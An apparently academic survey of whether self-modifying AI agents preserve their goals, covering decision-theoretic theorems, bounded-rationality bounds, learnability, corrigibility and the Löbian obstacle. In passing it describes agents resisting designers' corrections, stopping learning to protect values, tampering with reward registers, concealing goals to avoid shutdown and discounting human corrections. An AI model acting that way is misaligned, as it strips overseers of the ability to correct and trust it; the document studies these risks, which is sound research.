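This works because the model treats what an agent does to the world and what it does to itself as separate choices. In practice, a single action often affects both. Suppose a Mars rover can save an hour by driving over a rock that will damage its computer. If it ignores the damage, the shortcut looks strictly better, so the rule about ties won't stop it. The rover needs a forecast, but it may only need to predict that the rock would damage the computer, not how the damaged computer would behave.

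An agent that knows it is perfect does not need to forecast its successors. No successor can do better by u1 than a policy that is already optimal, so the agent can refuse every modification without examining it. An agent that is not optimal needs forecasts more, because it might miss an improvement if it refused every change.

### Why experience changes only beliefs in this framework

In these proofs, experience never changes what the agent values. The utility function already assigns a number to every possible history, including those in which the agent reads new books or moves to another town. Observations change the agent's beliefs about which history it is in and what will happen next, but they don't change the numbers. This supports the reply that experience changes only beliefs, and that what looks like a new value is an old one applied to new circumstances.

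The framework also lets an agent adopt a more accurate way of predicting the world, although Hibbard's proposition may seem to rule this out as a change to the agent itself. The agent has to judge a new method of prediction by learning from its history, because it can't do so by looking ahead with its existing method. Hibbard points out that the framework already includes this kind of learning.

This reply is unsatisfying because it applies to almost any behaviour. Everitt and colleagues show that, if self-modification is impossible, every policy is optimal for some utility function. That function gives full utility to a history if its latest action is the one the policy would have chosen, and none otherwise. So an agent that protects dogs in January and ignores them in February is maximising a fixed utility function over histories. Its values count as unchanged by this standard, even though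 its owner would hardly call them stable.

A real agent must also store its utility function in finite form, and may use concepts to do so. Hibbard proposes defining utility through a model of the world that the agent learns. The designer supplies a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent matches it to something in its model. The utility function is still a single function of the agent's history, but representation drift can occur because the agent may match the same specification to something else as it learns more.

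### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates the agent's abilities but strengthens the result, since an agent that won't harm its goals with unlimited power over itself won't do so with less power. Two other assumptions make the agent's task easier than it would be in practice.

One assumption is that the agent knows exactly what each modification does. Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step, so that the agent must learn the effects of changing itself. An agent that is unsure of these effects has to weigh the likely benefit of a change against the risk to its goal, as the pet-protecting agent did with its upgrade. It still uses current-utility evaluation, but it may now lose its goal, and if it misjudges the risk, it may accept a change that it should have refused.

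The other assumption is that experience never changes the agent's values without the agent choosing the change. In the model, the agent's next utility function depends on its own action and never on what it observes. The paper excludes even the case in which a designer changes the function back. But a person may take a job that changes her values without her choosing the change. The model could cover her case by treating taking the job as an action that modifies her values, but she would then have to know in advance how the job would change them.

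If a realistic agent knew that learning would change its utility function, it might try to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues raise this problem for systems that are meant to learn what people value and whose utility function changes as they learn. Such a system can instead have a fixed utility function that it is uncertain about. A realistic agent would also resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function. Under the theorem, an agent keeps its initial values whether they are good or bad.

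It also does not guarantee that the agent will do what its designers intended. The chess agent would not replace its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program to receive a high reward without winning. Omohundro describes a similar problem with a chess robot that counts its wins in a register. A robot whose goal is to maximise that number can increase it without playing, but a robot whose goal is to win actual games gains nothing by doing this.

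### Whether understanding the world can change a goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that the case for goal preservation depends on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world. The theorems treat the utility function as separate from the agent's knowledge, which can grow while the function stays the same. But an agent has to state its goal in terms it understands, and it may abandon those terms as it learns.

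Suppose an agent's goal is to keep the spirits of a town's animals at peace. It then studies biology and stops believing in spirits. Its goal now refers to something absent from every future it can imagine, so it can't use the goal to rank those futures. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that an agent whose picture of the world changes might translate its old goal into the new terms. Hibbard allows that a specification may match nothing in the agent's model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking for a match.

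An agent can easily translate its goal when learning only adds detail to the concepts in it. For example, an agent that learns that dogs are made of cells can go on protecting dogs. Translation is harder for the agent that believed in spirits. It could decide that peace means freedom from pain, or a decent burial, but its old goal gives it no reason to prefer either, so current-utility evaluation cannot settle the choice. Totschnig's objection is therefore strongest where learning undermines the concepts in a goal, and much weaker where it only adds detail.

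### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can give up a goal without violating means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, not on ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The three authors argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it no longer needs the means once the goal is gone.

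In a forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The paper's argument implies that Marian is never irrational, because she paints for as long as she wants the wall to be blue.

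The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that an agent should not normally deprive itself of means it will need later, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, since the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it later fails at a goal it still has. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first evening, that would be a mistake that evening, whatever she wanted the next day.

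Other readers suspected that the argument applied only to short-sighted agents. One imagined an agent choosing between two actions that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also changes its goal to making cakes. The actions are equally good if the agent counts only those ten paperclips, but it should refuse the change if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make. Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant, and that the paper didn't predict that AI systems would change their goals. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claimed only that an agent can give up its goal without violating instrumental rationality.

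An agent might judge all future states by its present values, or it might judge each state by the values it will have at the time. The first kind of agent will protect its values, while the second would want to acquire values that are easy to satisfy. Southan found it plausible that AI systems would be of the first kind, but noted that this is a further assumption, so Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their values would apply to fewer agents than they intended.

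The critic seems to be right about Marian if she wants a blue wall. If she only wants to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time, she loses nothing by forgetting about the wall, and she can't work out which of these to want by reasoning about means. The objection counts against the claim that every rational agent would preserve its goals. It doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the agent evaluates outcomes by its current utility function.

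### When other agents make it pay to change

An agent that uses current-utility evaluation may still have good reason to change its utility function if other agents can see that function. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off. Revealing this desire may deter others from harming it. Bostrom makes a similar point about promises. An agent might miss out on a good deal because nobody trusts it to keep its side of the bargain. It could solve this by making it a final goal to honour its commitments and letting others verify the change.

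Suppose the pet-protecting agent runs a shelter, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a neighbour will raid it and kill 30 animals. Punishing the neighbour would use up resources that could save 20 other animals, so the neighbour doesn't expect the agent to do it. If the agent gives itself a desire for retribution that the neighbour can see, the chance of a raid falls to 10 per cent. The expected loss then falls from 0.5 × 30 = 15 animals to 0.1 × (30 + 20) = 5, so the agent should change its utility function, as judged by the original one.

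This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails when the neighbour can inspect the agent's values and respond to them. The change also isn't value drift, because the agent's earlier values endorsed it.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argue that an AGI might alter its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, or resisting blackmail. They suggest that AGIs in highly competitive environments might even converge on nearly the same utility function. A reader in the forum discussion of the timing problem mentions a simpler motive: an agent that wants only paperclips might change its goal because people would turn it off if they discovered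 that goal.

Such a change may be hard to reverse. If the neighbour moves away, the agent would best serve its original values by deleting its desire for retribution and putting everything into protecting animals. But it now judges the future by its new utility function, so it may prefer to keep the desire and go after the neighbour. It could have avoided this by making the desire expire on a fixed date, as long as the threat still deterred the neighbour until then.

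## Theorems about agents that make errors

Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers only agents that always choose the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that an agent that falls slightly short of this standard may keep its values much less well. The paper uses the same model, in which the agent chooses a successor at every step, and works out how much value each of four imperfect agents could lose.

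### Four kinds of error

An ε-optimizer may choose actions that are slightly worse than the best. After a history h, its policy π satisfies

Q(h, π(h)) ≥ (the highest available Q after h) − ε

where Q(h, a) is again the value of taking action a. Since each action includes the choice of a successor, the agent may also pick a successor that is slightly worse than the best one.

The remaining agents make perfect choices based on faulty knowledge. A misaligned agent has a utility function whose values are all within ε of the correct ones. An ignorant agent gives any set of possible next observations a probability that may be off by up to ε. An impatient agent has a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, so it cares too little about later utility.

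Suppose the pet-protecting agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 each day, depending on how many animals are healthy. If γ is 0.9, its total discounted utility is at most 10. If ε is 0.01, an ε-optimizer starts out at most 0.01 below the best it could do, which is a thousandth of that maximum.

### How errors of choice can grow

A perfect agent rejects a successor that would lower its expected value by even 0.0045. An ε-optimizer with ε = 0.01 might accept it, and the loss may be much larger by the time it occurs. Tětek and colleagues prove that if the agent is an ε-optimizer at the start, the policy it has adopted by step t loses at most

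min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

compared with its first policy. This is an average over what the agent might observe, and it counts value from step t onwards without discounting it back to the start.

To prove this, suppose the policy in force at step t loses an amount d from then on. At step 1, the agent weights utility at step t by γ^(t−1), so the loss counts as γ^(t−1) × d. An ε-optimizer loses at most ε measured from step 1, so d is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The loss d is also at most 1/(1 − γ), the total utility available.

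With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. At step 67 it reaches its ceiling of 10, and from then on the theorem guarantees nothing.

An agent can perform this badly. Tětek and colleagues describe one that replaces itself at every step and can take either a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0. With the numbers above, the first 66 versions take the good action and all later versions take the bad one. The loss judged from step 1 is 0.9^66 × 10, or just under 0.01, so the first version counts as an ε-optimizer even though the loss judged from step 67 is 10.

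Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. The bound reaches its ceiling by step 9 if γ is 0.5 and by step 918 if γ is 0.99. Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care as little about the distant future as it does, they lose only 0.01. But they may care just as much about animals that live later as about those alive now, and have added discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues think this is the more likely reason.

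Because the bound is an average, an agent can also lose everything much sooner, if this is unlikely enough. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of first observing a flooded kennel, and it picks a successor that would respond to a flood by acting badly forever. Judged from step 1, the agent would lose 9 if the flood came, but its expected loss is 0.009, so it is still an ε-optimizer.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this agent with one that can't modify itself, whose loss never exceeds ε. However, the comparison requires the fixed agent to be within ε of the best after every history, but the self-modifying agent only at the start. A fixed policy could also specify 66 good actions followed by bad ones forever. Nothing limits the errors of later versions except the first version's heavily discounted view of them. If every version were within 0.01 of the best when its own turn came, the loss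 would stay at 0.01. The agent could be sure of this without predicting any version's choices, but it would need some reason to believe that every version met that standard.

### Why errors of knowledge do not grow

The worst-case loss for a misaligned agent is 2ε/(1 − γ). For an ignorant agent it is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

Neither formula contains t. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bounds compare as follows:

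| Agent | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal choices | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The misaligned agent can lose 0.2 because it may overrate what it chooses and underrate what it rejects. Suppose one way of running the shelter is worth 1 a day and another is worth 0.98, but the agent's utility function gives both 0.99. The agent may then choose the worse one every day and lose 0.02 a day, or 0.2 in total.

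Wrong beliefs can do more harm, because a single unexpected event may spoil everything that follows. Suppose the shelter is worth 1 a day until a disease gets in, and is worth nothing afterwards. One routine keeps the disease out, while another lets it in with a probability of 0.02 each day. If the agent believes the risk is 0.01 under both routines, it may pick the second and lose about 1.5 of a possible 10.

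These losses don't grow, because the agent's standards, though slightly wrong, don't get worse, and the agent never makes a mistake by those standards. It judges every successor by its current utility function and beliefs, so the theorem about perfect agents applies, and no later version does worse by those standards.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Suppose an impatient agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.95. It gives about half of all weight to the first six or seven steps, so it may choose a utility of 1 per step for that long and nothing afterwards over nothing for that long and 1 per step forever afterwards. By the correct discount factor, this choice can lose about 8.5 units of utility, where receiving 1 per step forever from the start is worth 20.

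Tětek and colleagues' results therefore support part of the argument for drift. An agent's errors in choosing can compound as it modifies itself, but errors in its picture of the world or in its initial utility function do not. These are all worst-case bounds, and the researchers do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. An agent that made small, independent mistakes might never choose a successor that failed completely after 66 good steps. They also consider random errors of knowledge. In a simple environment, an agent whose utilities are randomly too high or too low by 0.01 can lose 0.05 on average, a quarter of the worst case. They give no matching average for errors of choice and leave a full probabilistic analysis to future work.

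### What the ignorant agent still knows

The bound of 1.65 applies to the ignorant agent, which may be wrong about what it will observe after an action in the world but, like the perfect agent, knows exactly what each modification does. The bound does not cover an agent that can't tell what a new experience will do to its values.

An agent that cannot predict how experience will change its values may be closer to an ε-optimizer. Suppose the pet-protecting agent accepts an upgrade because it wrongly believes the upgrade will preserve its goal. Judged by its present values, it could have chosen better. The definition of an ε-optimizer depends only on how much worse the choice is, not on the reason for it. If the shortfall is within ε, the bound that grows with time applies, and if it is larger, the agent has even less of a guarantee.

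It might help if the agent knew it made errors and was therefore more reluctant to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues point out that in their model this knowledge would not necessarily be useful, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They suggest studying agents that can reason more accurately about their own limits than about the rest of the world. Such an agent could be unable to predict its later choices and still know that it should be cautious about changing itself.

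### When self-improvement destroys the ability to learn

An agent may also damage its ability to learn, which it needs to find and correct its mistakes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* how this could happen through changes that each raise the agent's utility.

Suppose the pet-protecting agent learns to tell sick animals from healthy ones by their temperature. It starts with rules of the form "sick if the temperature is above x" and picks the x that best fits the examples it has seen. The capacity of a set of rules, which learning theorists call its VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. These rules have a capacity of 1. Any one animal can be classified as sick or healthy by changing x, but no x classifies the cooler of two animals as sick and the warmer one as healthy.

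Capacity matters because a flexible set of rules can fit examples by accident. With n examples and a capacity of K, a rule's error rates on the examples and on new cases differ, with high probability, by at most about a constant times √(K/n). An agent that increases the capacity of its set of rules 100-fold therefore needs about 100 times as many examples to keep the same bound.

The agent in the paper changes itself whenever it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility, much as a Gödel machine would. Its utility includes how well it fits the examples it has, plus a small bonus for capacity. If it can always move to a larger set of rules that fits the examples perfectly, it will keep doing so. Eventually it can fit any set of examples, including any mistakes in them, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it will classify the next animal correctly. Each change was rational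 by the agent's own measure, but together they leave it with no assurance that it can learn.

The proof that the agent will add too much capacity depends on the bonus. Without the bonus, nothing prevents the agent from doing so, but the theorem does not show that it would. A designer could leave the bonus out, but might reasonably include it in the belief that a more flexible agent will be more useful later.

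Wang and colleagues also prove a condition for avoiding the problem. In the first version of the paper, an agent keeps its guarantee of learning if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of every set of rules it could reach. A later version requires the limit to apply to all of those sets combined. The change matters because an agent might be able to turn itself into any of infinitely many successors, each with only one rule for spotting sick animals. Every successor would have a capacity of zero, but if together they had every possible rule, the agent could fit any examples by choosing the right successor.

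Even the corrected condition concerns a guarantee of learning that holds whatever pattern the examples follow. Large neural networks often learn well without such a guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the risk accumulates when an agent increases its capacity over hundreds of changes. Their theorem shows that the guarantee disappears, but not how often learning would fail in practice.

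### A test that every change must pass

The paper's remedy is to let the agent change itself only if the change passes two tests. The agent's error rate on a separate set of examples must fall by a sufficient margin, and its new rules must stay within a limit on capacity that was fixed before it saw those examples. The margin allows for the chance that the agent has overestimated its old error rate and underestimated its new one. With high probability, every change that passes reduces the true error rate by at least some amount τ. For example, an agent that starts with an error rate of 0.5 can make at most ten changes if the best achievable rate is 0.3 and τ is 0.02.

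An agent that follows this rule measures its successor's performance now and checks that it is within a fixed limit, so the agent doesn't have to predict what the successor will learn or decide. The limit is the same for every new version, so it can't loosen little by little. The later version of the paper adds that the agent must either be unable to change the rule or allow only changes that keep the same limit.

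Wang and colleagues tested the rule on simple prediction tasks. In one experiment, a program learned to classify 150 examples and could repeatedly raise the degree of the polynomial it used, up to 30. The experimenters flipped 35 per cent of the labels. A program that accepted every increase unless it worsened the fit ended with an error rate of 0.409 on new examples, while one that followed the two tests ended with 0.350. The second rate is about as low as possible, because even a perfect classifier would disagree with the roughly 35 per cent of labels that were flipped.

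The check on separate examples may explain this result entirely, because the experimenters set the capacity limit at 31, which is the capacity of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. In another experiment, the rules stayed the same and the program could only keep training. A program that stopped after a set amount of training had a smaller gap between its error on old and new examples than one that continued for 50,000 updates. Both experiments show that unchecked changes can make a program fit its examples too closely, but neither involved a program with goals that could drift.

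Limited computing resources can also prevent learning. Wang and colleagues consider an agent that moves to hardware with a fixed number of memory states. With only eight states, it can remember at most eight different values of x in the temperature rule, however many animals it examines. The rules still have a capacity of 1, but the agent can no longer be sure of finding a good rule. An agent that simplified itself to save resources could make this mistake without changing its goal or its set of rules.

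### Keeping open the possibility of correction

An agent that loses its ability to learn may keep its goal but be unable to correct a misunderstanding of it. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying agent should remain "teachable", meaning it can still take in corrections after any series of changes it is allowed to make. Suppose the pet-protecting agent learns both from its own results and from the townspeople's complaints, and each upgrade halves the weight it gives to complaints. After ten upgrades, a complaint has less than a thousandth of its original effect. The agent may be as good as ever at keeping animals alive, so a test of its present behaviour would not reveal this change.

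The agent could also lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction. If its upgrades discard the distinction between pets and wild animals because it never improves the agent's score, the agent can't understand a later request to leave the foxes alone. In their position paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent might even have a reason to make such changes if it expects corrections to lower its utility. They do not claim to have observed the problem in deployed systems.

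Another approach is to give the agent a goal that permits correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that, from any goal that places no value on its own preservation, one can construct a new goal that accepts updates. Under a further condition on how the agent's choices about its goal affect the world, an agent with the new goal can otherwise behave as it would have under the old one. People could then correct its values without having predicted how they would go wrong. Tětek and colleagues leave such mechanisms out of their model, so the growing losses they describe apply to an agent that nobody can correct. But the theorem about accepting updates is also about optimal policies, so it does not establish that an agent that makes small errors in choosing its successors would pass on its willingness to be corrected.

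## Limits on self-prediction, and trust without prediction

An agent that makes small errors needs some reason to believe that its later versions will choose well. Logicians have proved that no agent can work out everything about its own future behaviour. Their proofs rule out only some kinds of self-knowledge, so it matters which kind an agent needs to keep its values.

### An agent that defies its forecast

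Suppose the pet-protecting agent will send its van either north or south tomorrow, and a forecaster tells it tonight which way the van will go. Whichever direction the forecaster names, the agent sends the van the other way. No forecast that the agent hears can be right, even though there are only two options and the forecaster may know everything about the agent and its surroundings.

This is a diagonal argument. Alan Turing used one to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. The forecaster can also be part of the agent. If the agent can consult a routine that forecasts its choices, and can act against the forecast, the routine will sometimes be wrong.

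Giving a probability doesn't always help. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability p that the van will go north, and the agent sends it south if p is at least 0.5 and north otherwise. The actual probability of going north is then 0 when p is at least 0.5 and 1 when p is lower, so the forecast is always wrong by at least 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct only if the agent responded to it by tossing a coin.

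The argument applies only to some predictions. A forecaster can be right every time by sealing the prediction in an envelope, or by predicting something the forecast doesn't affect, such as that the van will be back by evening. An agent with no wish to defy forecasts may also be easy to predict.

But even a cooperative agent has limited time and memory. It can store its own source code, but it can't decide by first simulating its whole decision, because the simulation would have to start by simulating the decision too, and so on without end. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is part of the world must rely on models that fit inside the world they describe, so its model of itself has to leave something out.

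### Rice's theorem and new versions of an agent

Rice's theorem extends the limit from stopping to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose the property is never harming an animal. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M without harming anything, but releases dogs onto a motorway if M ever stops. The second program is harmless exactly when M runs forever, so a perfect test for harmlessness would also determine whether M stops, and no procedure can do that for every program. In *Pessimism about AI safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a version of this argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in which an AI starts hurting people if some other program stops.

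Jilk uses Rice's theorem to argue that an AI system can't always prove that a new version keeps its purposes. He accepts that it may sometimes find a proof for a particular case, especially when the change is minor. But the system then has to check the proof with a program that itself needs checking, which leads to an infinite regress. He adds that formal proof can't cover changes such as faster transistors, or parts of the system that learn from physical measurements.

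But an agent choosing its successor doesn't have to judge every possible program. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They write programs whose behaviour they can check. The pet-protecting agent could likewise accept a successor only if every instruction that opens a kennel comes straight after a check that the outer gate is shut. It can test this by reading the code once. The test will reject some programs that are safe for subtler reasons, so the agent will miss some improvements. Rice's theorem rules out a test that always gives the right answer, but it allows one whose only errors are rejections of safe programs.

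Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this reply is less reassuring for AI than for calculators. A highly intelligent system can probably run any program, so they regard unpredictability as the default and put the burden of proof on anyone who claims the system is safe. But the ability to run any program need not make all of an agent's properties unpredictable. The agent could run an unknown program for one minute, stop it, and pass the result to the part that checks the gate. Whatever the program did, the kennels would stay shut until the gate was shut. Showing that the animals are safe is harder, because their safety depends on the world as well as the code, and nobody has a short test for it.

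Jilk's regress ends if the agent accepts one checker without proof. The agent takes this risk only once. If the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the checker is sound, and a sound checker never approves a bad change, the agent can be just as sure that a thousand approved changes were all good.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also offer an argument about individual intelligent systems, rather than all programs at once. They want to know whether people could predict that an AI will act safely, but their argument works through the AI's predictions about itself:

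1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were an algorithm that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would act safely, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects its safety.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

They support the first premise with the intuition that nobody can learn the result of weighing reasons without weighing them, and say they have no argument for it from first principles. They also accept that someone who knew a diner's brain in enough detail might predict whether she will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the diner could not save herself effort this way, because working out her choice from her brain states would take far more computation than choosing. The second premise rests on the ideas that a prediction algorithm has to be simpler than the agent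 it predicts and that an intelligent agent can use any procedure much simpler than itself.

But "the results of deliberation" can mean either the choice itself or some property of the choice. Suppose the pet-protecting agent has to house strays in a barn, a school or a church hall, and it can't say which until it has compared them. If its planner first rules out every plan that leaves the animals without water, the agent knows before comparing the rest that the chosen building will have water. The first premise is therefore plausible if it is about which building the agent will choose, but false if it is about whether that building will have water. A safety algorithm only has to establish properties of the choice, so the agent could use it without learning which option it will choose.

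A very intelligent agent might deliberate about the rule too, if its design lets it, since Jilk expects such an agent to question its purposes. It then couldn't take the water for granted. But the argument does not show that every intelligent agent must be able to reconsider everything.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument also applies only to predictions made with certainty. They concede that people often predict their own decisions with high probability. A person can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that she won't have ice cream for dinner. They conclude that their argument counts against provably safe AI but not against probabilistic predictions of safety. An agent that wants to keep its values can often make do with probabilities, as the pet-protecting agent did when it weighed the risk of an upgrade.

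They remain doubtful about probabilistic prediction because the stakes are so high, and ask for provable margins of error. They also appeal to the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. A predictor able to control an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and possibly as dangerous. This reading seems too strong. How much a controller has to represent depends on what it has to control, and a thermostat keeps a house warm by tracking only the temperature at one point.

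Another possible solution is a predictor that is more complex than the agent but not intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this idea purely speculative. Yet engineers already check some circuit designs with programs that work through every state the circuit can reach, which takes a lot of computation but no intelligence. These programs show that such predictors are possible, but they work on systems far simpler than a mind, so they do not show that one could predict an advanced AI.

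### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

As with Deep Blue, someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can't predict the next move but can be nearly certain who will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI, describes this state of mind. As a program becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write about characters more intelligent than their author.

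The same applies to an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. A reader of that article asks whether one could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all of its calculations on paper. One could, but that would be running Deep Blue very slowly, and the prediction would arrive long after the game. An agent can't use this method to decide whether to build a successor that thinks faster than it does.

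Vingean reflection is reasoning about such a successor in general terms. If the successor may face ten situations and has five possible responses to each, it could follow any of 5^10 = 9,765,625 policies. The agent doesn't have to find out which it will follow if it can show that, in every situation, whatever the successor does will be at least as good as doing nothing. The ideal agent that Everitt and colleagues describe anticipates the consequences of changing itself by averaging over everything its successor might encounter. With Vingean reflection, a less powerful agent might be able to anticipate them in outline.

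An agent needs this kind of reasoning even if it never rewrites itself. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of an agent that considers what will happen if it thinks for another minute. It can't know what it will conclude, or it would have no reason to go on thinking, but it can expect the conclusion to be better.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this replaces the problem of predicting behaviour with the problem of knowing goals. People can expect AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to win without predicting its moves, but only because they know its goal is to win. It is unclear how they could know the goals of a more general system. If a goal is just a summary of behaviour, so that saying rabbits want carrots only means that they tend to eat them, then one has to predict the behaviour to know the goal. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned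 the wrong one. For example, a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze might start painting the ground red once it has some paint. They grant that writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but doubt that anyone can build advanced AI that way.

The objection shows that confidence in a successor needs evidence, but the evidence needn't be a forecast of its moves. Deep Blue's programmers could rely on knowing the search procedure they had written, and someone who had never seen AlphaGo's code could rely on its record of wins. A record is good evidence only about situations like those already tried, so the robot's success in the maze is little evidence of what it will do with paint. An agent whose values come from experience has the same difficulty when it judges itself.

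### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that could prove things about its successor's code would have better evidence than a record of past behaviour. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) model agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They call these "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. The simplest version of the idea fails because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955, so the problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

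Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that has a default action and a clever but unreliable component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof, in some formal system T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default action. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well in expectation as it would by taking the default, however bad some of the suggestions are.

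Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor with the same design, which also uses T and has a default at least as good as the agent's own. To approve it, the agent needs a proof in T that the successor will do at least as well as the default. The proof looks easy:

1. The successor will either take its default or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the default, it does as well as the default.
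3. If it takes another action, then T proves that the action is at least as good.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so the action really is at least as good.

The agent can prove the first three steps in T by inspecting the successor's code. For the fourth step, T must prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for each statement φ about how good an action is. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only when it already proves φ.

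The proof of the theorem starts with a sentence ψ constructed to be equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ, and from these it proves φ. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ". If T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then it proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, and therefore φ.

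If the agent added the fourth step to T as an axiom, T could prove that every action open to the successor, even opening the kennels onto the motorway, is at least as good as the default. The agent would then approve anything. Without the axiom, the agent can't make this argument even for an exact copy of itself. It acts on T's proofs, but it can't prove in T that its successor would be right to do the same.

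### Too much trust

Fallenstein and Soares use the "procrastination paradox" to argue that the obstacle is more than a quirk of formal logic. An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button today or leave it and face the same choice tomorrow, running the same code. It reasons that if it leaves the button today, tomorrow it will either press it or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it leaves it. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

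The agent's mistake is to trust its later self's reasoning when that self trusts a still later one in the same way. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses ordinary set theory from completing the argument, so it presses the button. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

An agent also cannot avoid this problem simply by refusing to rewrite itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code alone is also a choice of successor. When the pet-protecting agent buys dog food, the purchase helps only if its later self feeds the dogs. To prove that buying the food is worthwhile, the agent may have to prove that its later self, which uses T, will act well.

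### Partial ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let T0 be ordinary set theory, and let T1 be T0 with the added axioms that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven steps, the successor uses T0 and can't approve another in this way. Starting at T1000 would only delay this, and each successor could prove less than the one before.

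Fallenstein found a way for the chain of successors to continue forever by restricting what the agent trusts them about. There is an infinite series of systems, all of which prove only true statements, and each can show that the next is right about statements that would fail at some definite time if they were false, such as "the AI never destroys the world". This excludes the claim that someone will eventually press the button, since no amount of waiting could refute it.

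Fallenstein and Soares put claims about expected utility into the required form by discounting later utility. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a utility of at most 1 at each step, everything after the first hundred steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total. The agent can therefore compare two plans as closely as it likes by checking finitely many steps. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes one kind of environment, a network of causes and effects with a particular structure, where an agent can prove what it needs to approve successors like itself. All these results require an agent that can prove facts about its surroundings, and Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

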